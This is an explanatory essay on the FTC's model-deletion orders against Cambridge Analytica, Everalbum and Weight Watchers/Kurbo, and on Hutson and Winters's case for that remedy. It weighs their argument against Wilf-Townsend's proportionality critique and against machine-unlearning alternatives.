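# The FTC orders behind Hutson and Winters's case for model deletion: Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Weight Watchers/Kurbo

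## What is model deletion, and what do Hutson and Winters argue?

Model deletion is an order to destroy a machine-learning model or algorithm, usually because a company built it with data it had no right to use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers and competition, issued the first such order in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It obtained two more, in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, and in 2022 against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. In *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, published in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* in January 2024, the American lawyers Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters draw on these orders to argue more generally that businesses causing algorithmic harm should face the destruction of large parts of their AI work, including models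 and algorithms affected by illegally acquired data.

Until 2019 regulators had not gone that far. Wilf-Townsend's law review article *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) describes three standard responses to the misuse of data: a fine, an order to destroy the data, and an enforceable promise to behave differently in future. All three let the company keep whatever it had made from the data. Less than three months before the Cambridge Analytica order, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented, in part because the fine would not remove the value the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm.

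### Why a model outlives its data

The complaint depends on the fact that a model can work without the data used to train it. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that recognises handwritten numbers. Such a model is typically a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called a weight. During training, a program runs images of handwritten numbers through the network, checks its guesses, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Training produces the final weights. When the model is given a new picture of a seven, it computes its answer from only that picture and the weights. The company could therefore erase every training image and still copy, license or sell a model that reads numbers exactly as well as before.

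A large model's weights are also expensive to produce. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training the most powerful language models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who holds the weights can largely reproduce a model's abilities without paying for the training again. An order to delete only the data may therefore leave the wrongdoer with the more valuable asset.

Models and data are less separate than the example suggests. Given the right prompt, some models reproduce parts of their training data word for word or nearly so, which shows that copies of the data can remain in the weights. In those cases, deleting the dataset doesn't fully delete the data.

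Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove bad data from a model while keeping the rest. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) sorts the techniques into three families. In the most rigorous, the developer either retrains the model from scratch or prepares for removal in advance by splitting the data into separate portions, training a small model on each, and combining their answers. With advance preparation, a deletion request requires retraining only the small model trained on that record. This gives strong assurance of removal, but the developer must plan for it before training begins, and the retraining can still be expensive.

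A second family adjusts the weights of a finished model to reduce the influence of particular data. In the best-known case, researchers tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. Training the model had taken 184,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, while adjusting it took about one. But traces of the data can remain, and a determined attacker may be able to recover them. The third family consists of filters and trained refusals, which stop a model from disclosing personal information but don't remove it from the model.

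Hutson and colleagues call model deletion blunt but decisive, and they regard unlearning as a supplement to it. They want the severity of the remedy to match the gravity of the violation. The three FTC orders required the companies to delete or destroy the affected models. The orders did not scale the remedy in this way or offer unlearning as an alternative.

### What the FTC can act against, and how

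No federal statute specifies when an American company must delete a model. The FTC relied mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and does not mention data or software.

A deceptive practice is one likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Even without a falsehood, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An app that promises to erase its users' photos but keeps the photos has deceived them. An app that secretly records its users to train a speech model may have made no promise, and the FTC would probably have to argue that the recording was unfair. The difference matters for model deletion because a deception case depends on what the company told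 people, so another company could do the same thing with the same kind of data, disclose it properly, and commit no deception.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires the online services it covers to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Adults have no equivalent federal law, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the FTC relies on Section 5 for most people's data. State laws and federal statutes for particular sectors also cover some of that data.

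The FTC can turn a suspected violation into a binding order in more than one way. In its own adjudication, the Commission issues a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. An administrative law judge holds a hearing, makes findings of fact and reaches a legal conclusion. The company can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the Commission's factual findings if the evidence supports them. If the company never answers the complaint, it is in default, and the FTC may treat the complaint's allegations as fact.

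Most companies would rather settle. In a consent order, the company accepts terms negotiated with the FTC, and the Commission issues them as an order without a trial. The government can also go straight to federal court. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a judge for an injunction, and the Justice Department often works with the agency on COPPA cases. If the two sides settle there, the judge approves the terms as a stipulated order. Of the three model-deletion orders, Cambridge Analytica's came from adjudication, Everalbum's was a consent order, and Kurbo's was a stipulated order of a federal court.

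### From disgorgement to deletion

The FTC's early name for the remedy was algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement is an established remedy in equity, the part of the law that gives judges some freedom to fit relief to the case. It makes wrongdoers give up what they gained from the wrong. For example, a seller who lied about a pill gives up the money from its sales, which can go back to the buyers.

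Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, applied the idea to data in a speech in February 2021. The agency routinely recovered money from companies that had marketed products deceptively, Slaughter argued, so in privacy cases it should make violators give up the unlawfully collected data and the algorithms they had derived from it. Hutson and Winters (2022), in an early draft of *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, use the speech to explain why the remedy is intuitive. In an article later in 2021, Slaughter and two colleagues wrote that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or any algorithm developed with it. Wilf-Townsend quotes the message, "Not worth it," for companies tempted to train AI models that way.

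The principle is attractive and broad. Read literally, it applies to any algorithm developed with illegal data, however little that data contributed. It would cover a model that owes a small part of its accuracy to illegally collected photos and the rest to lawful ones.

The comparison with money also breaks down because nobody receives a deleted model. Disgorged profits go to somebody, but when a company deletes a model, neither the FTC nor the people whose data went into it receive anything. Hutson and Winters already conceded in the early draft that "disgorgement" was an imperfect term for this reason. They also had doubts about "algorithmic", because no algorithm carries out the deletion and because the controversies they cared about usually centre on models. In the usage Wilf-Townsend follows, "algorithm" is the broader term and covers any set of rules for solving a problem, while a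 model is what a training algorithm produces from data. The draft nevertheless had "Algorithmic Disgorgement" as its subtitle, which became "Model Deletion" in the published article.

There is also a legal reason to prefer the plainer name. Courts limit disgorgement to gains that the wrong caused. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion as the FTC has ordered it has no such limit, so the old label can suggest a basis in legal doctrine that the remedy lacks. The FTC itself had begun to say "model deletion" by February 2024. Usage elsewhere is still unsettled, and at least one version can mislead readers. In *Explaining model disgorgement*, an overview for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, LaLonde uses "disgorgement" only for removing the offending data and its effects from a model that survives, which is roughly what others call unlearning, and "destruction" for the loss of the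 whole model. Under those definitions, the FTC's orders required destruction.

The law professor Tiffany Li also used the word "destruction". Hutson and Winters's draft credits Li's earlier work on "algorithmic destruction" as important. Li also described the "algorithmic shadow", the imprint of training data that remains in a model after someone deletes the data. If the shadow is part of the injury, a right to data deletion does not cure it. Li therefore proposed that privacy laws include model deletion both as a right that individuals could invoke themselves and as a remedy that an agency seeks after a violation. Hutson and Winters describe the legislative part of their draft as a direct extension of this work.

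### The authors and their thesis

When the article came out, Hutson was an associate at Hintze Law, and Winters was senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, and led its project on AI and human rights. Hutson had earlier worked on facial recognition policy at the University of Washington's technology law clinic and now directs the clinic. In a 2026 podcast from the University of Washington School of Law, Hutson complained that regulators had mostly failed to police the use of personal data in AI, and called the FTC's model-deletion orders the exception.

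Hutson and Winters argue that model deletion is an essential tool of consumer protection. In the early draft, they reason that the harms done by a model built on wrongly obtained data overlap and are hard to trace, so enforcers need a comprehensive remedy that companies have reason to fear. They recommend that state and federal legislators write model deletion into statute, and that state and federal enforcers use it more aggressively under the laws they already have. They think existing consumer protection law supports model deletion only by implication, and they want a statute partly to protect the remedy from legal challenge.

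Hutson and Winters keep this position in the published article. They write in its opening lines that harmful models "can and should be broken" and, more specifically, deleted. Later, in phrases that Wilf-Townsend quotes, they call the remedy a "unique and viable enforcement option" and say that it "levels the playing field for law enforcement".

The two versions differ in name and in the number of cases they cover. Hutson and Winters presented the unfinished draft at the We Robot conference in Seattle in September 2022. Its passages on financial regulators and state attorneys general were partly notes for later research, and its account of the FTC's practice relied only on the Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Kurbo orders. According to LaLonde, Hutson and Winters's analysis covers five cases, adding those against Ring, Amazon's home-security camera company, and Edmodo, an education technology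 company.

The dates fit that account. Margot Kaminski, reviewing Wilf-Townsend's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, places both additional orders in 2023, after the draft but before the published version. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also counted five model-deletion cases in July 2023. Hutson and Winters still use the original orders in the published article. They open with two examples that are recognisably Everalbum and Kurbo: a business that misleads users about whether their uploaded photos train facial recognition models, and a mobile app that collects minors' data without verifiable parental consent and trains nutrition models on it.

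## What did the three orders find, and what did they require?

### Cambridge Analytica

The algorithm in the Cambridge Analytica case began as academic research. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that they could predict a person's scores on five personality traits, including openness and neuroticism, from the public Facebook pages the person "liked". For example, Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips writes in the *Opinion of the Commission* that accompanied the order that liking pages about George W. Bush, rap and hip-hop, and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could point to a conservative and conventional personality.

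Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell this kind of profiling to American political campaigns. In June 2014 its British affiliate, SCL Elections, signed a contract on its behalf with a company founded by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university. Facebook had announced that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends, but existing apps could keep it for another year. Kogan already had an app, which he reworked into the GSRApp, also known as "thisisyourdigitallife".

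A survey firm recruited Americans, who received a few dollars for answering questions and letting the app download data from their Facebook profiles. Kogan used their survey answers and likes to train an algorithm that could predict personality from likes alone. The app had also collected the likes of the participants' friends, so the algorithm could score people who had never answered a question or opened the app. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score. Kogan's company then matched the scores to US voter records, without which the scores would have had little value to a campaign.

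The app collected data from 250,000–270,000 users and from 50–65 million of their friends, including at least 30 million identifiable US consumers. The algorithm was trained on the users' data and then applied to their friends, a group roughly 200 times larger.

At first, half of the survey participants refused to give the app their Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica, its chief executive Alexander Nix, and Kogan then added a promise to the request: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each user's Facebook ID, a unique number that leads to the person's profile. This false promise was the first of three deception counts.

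The other two counts concerned Privacy Shield, a framework for moving personal data from the European Union to the United States. The company kept advertising its membership after its certification lapsed in May 2018. It also claimed to follow the framework's principles, although it had not given the Commerce Department a required assurance about data it still held. The GSRApp data predated the company's membership, so only the first count relates to the algorithm. The FTC did not allege an unfair practice.

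The FTC's *Final Order*, issued on 25 November 2019, required Cambridge Analytica to delete all the personal information it had collected through the app, along with any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated even partly from that information. This covers Kogan's scoring algorithm and the personality scores it produced.

The order took effect 60 days after service. The company then had ten days to delete the material and 30 days to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Within the first ten days it also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it. If a government agency, such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, held some of the material, the company could wait to delete it until the agency returned it. The order imposed no fine, but it permanently barred the company from using, selling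 or benefiting from the data.

The deletion clause is broader than the deception it addresses. The false promise appeared on a screen that only the app's users saw. Their friends received no promise, but the clause also covers their data because the app collected it. Phillips cites the FTC's general power to write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations, but he describes the deletion clause in a single sentence and gives no specific reason for including algorithms.

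By then, little of Cambridge Analytica was left to comply with the order. The company had filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which ends in liquidation, in May 2018, more than a year before the FTC's complaint. It never answered the complaint, and its bankruptcy trustee did not object when the FTC's lawyers asked for a decision without a trial. The Commission therefore took the alleged facts as established.

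After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had done so, but Phillips found that other individuals or entities still had the data, or models based on it. The order bound Cambridge Analytica's successors, as well as its staff, agents and anyone acting with them who had notice of the order, but it did not cover an unconnected person who had a copy.

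The FTC dealt separately with the two main individuals, Kogan and Nix, and provisionally accepted consent orders from them in July 2019. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes the same duty to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, generally within ten days, and to swear that they had done so. Both also had to name the people they had shared the material with. Kogan's order was arguably more useful, because Kogan had built the algorithm and, under the 2014 contract, Kogan's company had kept the original dataset. That company had dissolved in 2017, so an order against Kogan personally closed a gap that the Cambridge Analytica order might have left.

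### Everalbum

Everalbum, unlike Cambridge Analytica, was still in business and selling face recognition. About 12 million people had installed its photo-storage app, Ever. In February 2017 the app added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the feature was on by default and users at first had no way to turn it off. In May 2018 the app began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition. It didn't ask users elsewhere until April 2019. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 users who eventually made a choice said no.

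From July 2018, Everalbum told users on a help page that by turning on face recognition they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use their face data, but most users had not turned it on themselves. The first deception count was that Everalbum had falsely implied it used face recognition only when a user enabled it.

The second count concerned account deactivation. Everalbum told users that deactivating an account would delete its photos and videos. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, but the company deleted none of their photos or videos until at least October 2019.

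Neither count accuses Everalbum of deceiving users about training, although the complaint describes the training in detail. Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with faces from public datasets to make four new datasets. It left out blurry images, duplicates and faces from deactivated accounts. In three of the four, it also left out faces its software judged to belong to children under 13.

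| Dataset | Further limits on whose photos Everalbum used | What happened to the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None described | Discarded after testing |
| April 2018 | No users it believed to be US or EU residents | Discarded after testing |
| June 2018 | No users it believed to be residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Sent to a federal standards institute for accuracy testing |
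| August 2019 | Only users who had opted in to face recognition | Used in Ever and sold to businesses under the Paravision name |

So the technology that Everalbum sold, for purposes such as security and payments, came from the dataset with the strongest claim to consent. Even that consent was weak, because the pop-up message asked users whether Ever should use face recognition to create albums of them and their friends, and didn't mention a commercial product for other companies. The FTC could perhaps have brought a third count over this omission, but it didn't.

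The settlement covered the Paravision technology anyway. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set out three deletion duties:

- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete face embeddings unless the users concerned had expressly consented to their creation. A face embedding is a string of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face, so that it can compare one face with another.
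- Also within 90 days, it had to delete all "Affected Work Product", defined as models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of the Ever mobile app. Biometric information included pictures of faces.

Everalbum had to provide a sworn statement for each duty. It could keep material only where the law or a government agency required it, except that it could keep a user's embedding with that user's express consent. The clause on models has no exception for consent, so Everalbum would have had to delete the Paravision model even if every person in the August 2019 dataset had consented. It could train new models on its users' faces if it first explained every intended use clearly, outside its privacy policy, and obtained express consent.

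When the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement in January 2021, Chopra called the forfeiture of the technology "an important course correction" in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. He contrasted it with two 2019 settlements, one in the YouTube case and one in which Facebook paid $5 billion but kept its face recognition technology. The Cambridge Analytica order already had a similar clause, but that company was defunct, so Everalbum was the first of the three with a working product to lose.

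Chopra described the order as covering technology "enhanced by any improperly obtained photos". The definition is broader because it includes photos from all Ever mobile app users, regardless of how the company obtained them.

Chopra regretted that Everalbum paid nothing. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, made the same complaint in its public comment. The FTC's reply, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021), explained that the agency had never acted against the company before and that Section 5 does not allow a civil penalty for a first offence. Chopra partly blamed the commissioners, because they could have turned their past decisions on deceptive data practices into a formal rule, and violating such a rule can carry penalties. Without a fine, the loss of the models was potentially the most expensive part of the order.

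The FTC voted 4–0 in May 2021 to finalise its settlement with Everalbum without changing the terms. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The agency also promised to publish the company's compliance report, as the World Privacy Forum had requested.

Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in September 2021, and its chief executive, Doug Aley, swore to that report on 5 May 2022. Paravision states in the report that it submitted all three deletion statements on time and that it had not trained the technology it sells on any data from Ever, the app it had shut down in September 2020. It says the training images came from public datasets, from employees who had consented in writing, and from outside suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent.

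The report has only one sentence on the deletion, which doesn't specify the models or the date, and it refers to earlier statements that are not attached. The signatory could be prosecuted for perjury if the report were false, and the order allowed FTC staff to demand records and interview employees. But the order did not require an independent audit of the deletion, so the public evidence is the company's own sworn statement.

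Paravision may also have deleted the affected models before it had to. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company had already deleted the training data and algorithms by the time the settlement became final, though the FTC's investigation may well have prompted this. The company survived, and its 2022 report describes its technology as among the highest ranked in the world in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, a standard set of accuracy tests.

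### Weight Watchers and Kurbo

Kurbo was a weight-management programme for children as young as eight. Users recorded their food, exercise and weight. Weight Watchers, which later became WW International, bought the company in August 2018 and relaunched the app a year later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed at the FTC's request, states that Kurbo had more than 279,500 users between 2014 and February 2020, including at least 18,600 with a recorded age under 13.

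The complaint charges that the companies violated the FTC's rule implementing COPPA. Until November 2019 the app gave parents no notice that it collected children's data. It then put a notice behind a series of links that parents did not have to open, and later added a box to tick. The notice was still incomplete, and until August 2021 the companies did not try to check that the person ticking the box was a parent. On the website, customers of the paid service supplied credit card details, which the rule accepts as parental consent. The government argued that this consent was invalid too, because the notice had not told parents everything they were agreeing to.

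Children could also easily avoid involving a parent by selecting "I am at least 13" on the sign-up screen and entering an earlier birth year. Hundreds of users signed up as 13 or older, later corrected their birthdates to show that they were under 13, and kept their access. The companies began deactivating such accounts only after FTC staff contacted them.

The last charge was that the companies kept children's data too long. Until August 2021 they kept it indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it. After that they kept it for three years, whether or not the child still used the account.

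The complaint does not allege that either company trained a model on this data. The app used a child's age to calculate body mass index and labelled foods red, yellow or green, but the complaint does not connect either feature with machine learning. Its list of requested remedies does not mention algorithms either. Such a model may still have existed. The government had no need to allege training, because collecting the data without valid consent was enough to violate the rule. But Hutson and Winters open their published article with an app that trains nutrition models on children's data, which goes beyond what the government alleged against Kurbo.

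The model-deletion clause appears in the settlement, which the court approved on 3 March 2022. A newsletter from the law firm Wiley, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), quotes its main terms. Within 30 days the companies had to destroy the personal information in any account for which a parent had not by then received direct notice and given verifiable consent. Within 90 days they had to destroy any Affected Work Product and confirm this in a sworn statement. The definition closely follows Everalbum's and covers models developed even partly with "Personal Information Collected from Children through the Kurbo Program". As with Everalbum, late consent allowed the companies to keep the data but not a model developed with it.

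The FTC's press release described the clause more narrowly than it is written. It said the companies had to destroy work product that used data "illegally collected from children", but the definition doesn't require the data to have been collected illegally. The same narrow reading appears in WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The difference may have been small in this case, because the government considered the notice defective on both the app and the website, which would make the collection of most or all of the children's data unlawful. For a company that had collected some of its data properly, the choice of reading could determine whether it had to delete a model.

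WW and Kurbo also agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The FTC could obtain a penalty from them, but not from Everalbum, because the law allows civil penalties for knowing violations of the COPPA rule. The maximum at the time was $43,792 per violation. According to Fox Business's *WW International to pay $1.5M fine, delete kids' personal data*, Kurbo disputed that it had violated COPPA and said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

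Student Privacy Compass's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies Kurbo as the first COPPA case with this remedy. The remedy's effect on the companies is much less clear. They had to destroy any model they had trained on the children's data, but if they had not trained one, the clause required little more than a sworn statement.

### The three orders compared

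All three clauses identify the models by where their training data came from, and none requires proof that the company had collected a particular record unlawfully.

| | Cambridge Analytica | Everalbum | Weight Watchers/Kurbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Issued 25 November 2019 | Final in May 2021 | Approved by the court on 3 March 2022 |
| **Charge** | Deception: three counts, one about the app | Deception: two counts, on face recognition settings and on deletion | COPPA: failures of notice, consent and retention |
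| **Models covered** | Any derived in whole or in part from personal information collected through the GSRApp | Any developed in whole or in part with biometric information from Ever mobile app users | Any developed in whole or in part with children's personal information collected through Kurbo |
| **Only unlawfully collected data?** | No. All personal information from the app, including data about friends | No. Biometric information from all users of the mobile app, including those who opted in | No. All children's personal information, although the FTC's press release says "illegally collected" |
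| **Deadline for deleting models** | 10 days after the order took effect | 90 days after the order was issued | 90 days after the court entered the order |
| **Proof** | Sworn statement within 30 days of the order taking effect | Sworn statement within 90 days, and a compliance report after a year | Sworn statement within 90 days |
| **Penalty** | None | None | $1.5 million |
| **Known result** | Company already bankrupt; others still held the data or models based on it | Company swore that it had complied and no longer sold technology trained on Ever data | No public allegation that an affected model existed |

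## What lessons do Hutson and Winters draw, and do they hold?

Hutson and Winters draw three lessons from the orders: the threat of losing a model makes companies more careful about data, enforcers need specific legal duties to use the remedy routinely, and future orders must be easier to carry out and check. The argument about deterrence appears in much the same terms in the early draft of 2022 and the published article. The other two arguments come from the draft, in which Hutson and Winters had not yet filled in some of their evidence.

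### Deterrence

An order to delete only the data does little to discourage a company that collected it to build a model, because the company keeps the model. Wilf-Townsend, a critic of model deletion in its present form, points out that the model can also help train its successors. For example, a model trained on real faces can help generate artificial ones to train a later model.

A large enough fine could in theory deter as well as deletion, but Wilf-Townsend sees no reason to think that existing fines or damages come near that level. A company that has paid for a past wrong can also go on profiting from the model. Deletion stops that use, and the enforcer doesn't have to estimate what the use is worth. This matters most in a case like Everalbum's, where the FTC could not impose a fine.

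Hutson and Winters stress in the early draft that a small mistake could have serious consequences. A privacy policy that fails to mention one kind of training could contaminate a model, and deleting that model could close a company that depends on it. They expect firms to respond by checking and documenting where their data comes from. In the published article, they write that model deletion would "disincentivize wanton data extractionism", a phrase Wilf-Townsend quotes.

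Hutson and Winters accept that model deletion is a blunt remedy, and they defend its bluntness. Companies gather personal data on a huge scale because they have strong incentives to, and Hutson and Winters think a remedy has to hurt companies to change those incentives.

Wilf-Townsend replies that the harm to the company may bear no relation to the wrong, and calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of illegal data is enough to require deleting the model. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If using them, or even a single 500-word blog post, had turned out to be illegal, an order in the FTC's usual wording would have required OpenAI to destroy the model, although it could have written code and translated documents about as well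 without that text.

The law sometimes sets a penalty above the harm. If enforcers catch only one violator in four, for instance, a penalty of four times the harm may be needed to deter the others. But that penalty is still based on the harm, while the cost of deletion depends on the model. Wilf-Townsend worries that companies would stop building useful models under such a rule, and that anyone with a small claim could threaten a developer's existence to extract a large settlement. Public agencies might use the power with restraint, but private litigants have little reason to.

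The rule also weakens the incentive to be careful, at least for developers of the largest models. They often can't establish the origin of every item in their training data, so a careful developer may still end up with some illegal data and face the same order as a careless one. Hutson and Winters's reasoning is much more convincing for a company like Kurbo, which collected data directly from its users and could control how it did so.

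Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts and agencies start with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the illegal data. Precision is often unnecessary: nobody needs an exact figure to see that one John Irving novel contributed little to GPT-4. If the illegal data supplied most of the value, deletion is probably appropriate. If it supplied less, other considerations could still justify deletion:

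- **Culpability.** Knowing or repeated violations favour deletion. Good-faith reliance on a data supplier's assurances counts against it.
- **Hardship.** The court compares what the company would lose with the harm the model would go on causing. Wilf-Townsend's analogy is a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let it stand, and award money instead, if the intrusion is small, removal is expensive and the builder didn't know.
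- **Other people.** Businesses or patients may depend on the model, or it may expose the private information of people who are not in the case.
- **Alternatives.** Further training, output filters or a fee for each infringing output might be enough, although deletion is sometimes easier for a court to supervise.

Agencies have a particular reason to be cautious about ordering deletion, because they can't easily agree on the public's behalf to accept payment instead of enforcing the order. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can make that bargain, so a valuable model may survive.

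Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's uses of the remedy so far have arguably been proportionate, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised tools that relied heavily on illegal data. That is hard to dispute for Cambridge Analytica, whose algorithm was trained on data from people who had received a false promise. The Everalbum case is less clear. Wilf-Townsend takes the FTC's charge about face recognition settings to cover training as well, and notes that the company misled users in all but a few jurisdictions. But the only user photos used to develop the technology it sold came from people who had opted in to face recognition, so it is uncertain how much of the model's value depended on the deception.

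None of the three orders is evidence that other companies became more careful. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, Everalbum survived under a new name, and Kurbo may have had no model to lose. The argument that model deletion deters violations therefore rests on reasoning about incentives. It is strongest when the company could have avoided the violation and the illegal data mattered to the model.

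### Clear rules

Under Section 5, the FTC must show that a practice was unfair or deceptive, and a majority of commissioners must support the case. In the early draft, Hutson and Winters argue that this makes enforcement slow and vulnerable to political interference. COPPA instead gives companies specific duties, and Hutson and Winters think the FTC obtained a strong settlement from Kurbo because the breaches were easy to show. They say the other two cases involved flagrant practices that stayed in the news for months.

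They conclude that adults need a comparable privacy law, so that strong enforcement doesn't depend on a scandal. The law would include data minimisation, a duty to collect only the data a stated purpose requires and to keep it no longer than necessary. Enforcers could rely on a breach of that duty when they could not prove deception or win enough votes. The draft also proposes audits, assessments of a system's likely effects, and a right for individuals to sue.

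Everalbum is a problem for this argument. The FTC had no specific law on face data and settled the case under Section 5 alone, yet it obtained a deletion clause that it later reused almost word for word in Kurbo. The commissioners approved the final order 4–0, and the conduct, mainly a misleading help page and a failure to delete photos, was not especially dramatic.

Specific duties don't guarantee model deletion either. The 2019 YouTube case also involved COPPA, but Google paid a fine and kept its algorithm. Wilf-Townsend cites a 2023 case in which the government accused Amazon of breaking COPPA with children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices. The order restricted future use of the recordings but let Amazon keep the models it had already trained. COPPA made the violations easier to prove, but the government still had to decide whether to demand that the models be deleted.

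A narrower version of the lesson holds. The FTC would find it harder to use Section 5 against a company that said nothing about training, or disclosed it in terms few people read, than against Everalbum. A law with specific duties could cover such a company, and could also allow fines for a first violation, as COPPA did in Kurbo. These are good reasons for a privacy law that covers adults, but they don't show that the FTC needs one to obtain model deletion.

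Clear rules would also make proportionality a more pressing problem. An incomplete privacy notice can be as easy to prove as deliberate concealment, and under the FTC's usual wording the company would have to delete the model in both cases. Legislators who followed Hutson and Winters's advice would need to decide which breaches were serious enough to require deletion.

### Workability

All three orders describe the models to be deleted by the data used to train them, without naming any. In the early draft, Hutson and Winters argue that enforcers should at least list the algorithms or products they already know are affected. The FTC could have done this in Everalbum, because it had identified four datasets and the product built from one of them in its complaint. The order would still have to cover affected models that weren't listed, or the company could keep any the agency had missed.

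The existing wording of the Kurbo order covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with children's personal information. Suppose the company had trained a single nutrition model on the records of all its users. The government counted more than 279,500 users, at least 18,600 of whom (about 6.7%) had a recorded age under 13. The true share of children may have been higher because some gave a false age. Kurbo would have had to delete the whole model, including what it had learned from the other 260,900 people.

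The percentage alone doesn't show whether that would be excessive. If the model mainly advised eight-year-olds, the children's records might account for most of its value. Kurbo could also have kept the other users' records and trained a replacement, which might cost little for a small nutrition model. Replacing a large language model could be enormously expensive, even if the illegal share of its data were far smaller than 6.7%.

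To comply with any such order, a company has to know which data went into which model, which may mean reconstructing training decisions from years earlier. Hutson described a deeper difficulty in the podcast from the University of Washington School of Law. Training spreads the influence of the data across billions of numbers, so no one can remove data from a language model the way they would take a file from a cabinet and shred it. The FTC's wording avoids that difficulty because the company needs to know only that the data went into the model, which it could learn from good training records. An order to remove the data's influence and keep the model would be much harder to carry out.

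Many companies also buy a model from a larger developer and train it further on their own data. Hutson and Winters warn that such a company might read an order too narrowly, even in good faith. Suppose a shop buys a general image model and adapts it with illegally collected photos of its customers. The order would cover the adapted model but not the supplier's original, which wasn't trained on those photos. If the supplier itself collected its training data illegally, many customers may hold models built on the original, but a court order generally doesn't bind people outside the case. For example, anyone can download the weights of Meta's LLaMA, and Wilf-Townsend points out that an order against Meta would not reach the millions of copies that other people hold.

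A company might also train a second model on the first model's outputs. Under the Everalbum and Kurbo wording, it could argue that it did not use the original data to develop the second model. The Cambridge Analytica wording is harder to avoid because it covers any work product that "originated" even partly from the data. Hutson and Winters want future orders to cover these derivatives explicitly and to make companies list them.

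To verify deletion, the three orders rely on sworn statements, and Kurbo also had to keep compliance records for ten years. In the early draft, Hutson and Winters object that this places great trust in an industry with a history of misleading claims, and that companies may use trade secrecy to resist scrutiny. They propose independent, publicly funded bodies with the power to trace the affected data and models and confirm their deletion. They also want rules requiring companies to record where data comes from and how they use it, so that a company can't escape an order because its records are poor.

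The criticism of sworn statements is persuasive. Paravision, for example, publicly accounted for its deletion in a single sentence. But an inspector would solve only part of the problem, because checking a company's servers can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Others still held the Cambridge Analytica data, or models based on it, after Kogan and SCL Elections certified its deletion.

Better records would help most, but a company has to keep them before it breaks the law, and an order issued afterwards can require them only for the future. Hutson and Winters suggest that the FTC could require companies to keep these records through its orders or a general rule, or that legislators could do so in a privacy law. A general rule or statute would be more useful, since it would also apply to companies the FTC had not yet investigated.

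### Machine unlearning as a narrower order

In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson moves some way towards Wilf-Townsend's position. Hutson and colleagues cite the argument about proportion and propose two-stage settlements, in which the company must delete the model only if it can't remove the influence of the illegal data. The order would name acceptable techniques, set deadlines and require tests. It could also be stricter for deliberate misuse than for negligence.

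The hypothetical Kurbo model shows how this might work. Suppose the company had divided its users into 15 equal groups, trained a small model on each, and combined their predictions. If every group included some children, removing the children's data would require retraining all 15 models. But the children would almost exactly fill one group, so if Kurbo had put them there, it could drop that group's model and keep the other 14. The FTC's wording would still require Kurbo to delete the combined system, so the agency would have to write a different clause.

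Removal can be fast if developers prepare for it. Hutson and colleagues describe experiments with ARCANE, a design that trains a separate network for each category of data. It cut removal time from nearly 45 minutes to about three, while accuracy on the other categories fell by less than one percentage point. Splitting the data can also make removal easier to verify. If the retraining procedure is fixed, an auditor can repeat it and check that it produces the same weights, which is much better evidence than a sworn statement.

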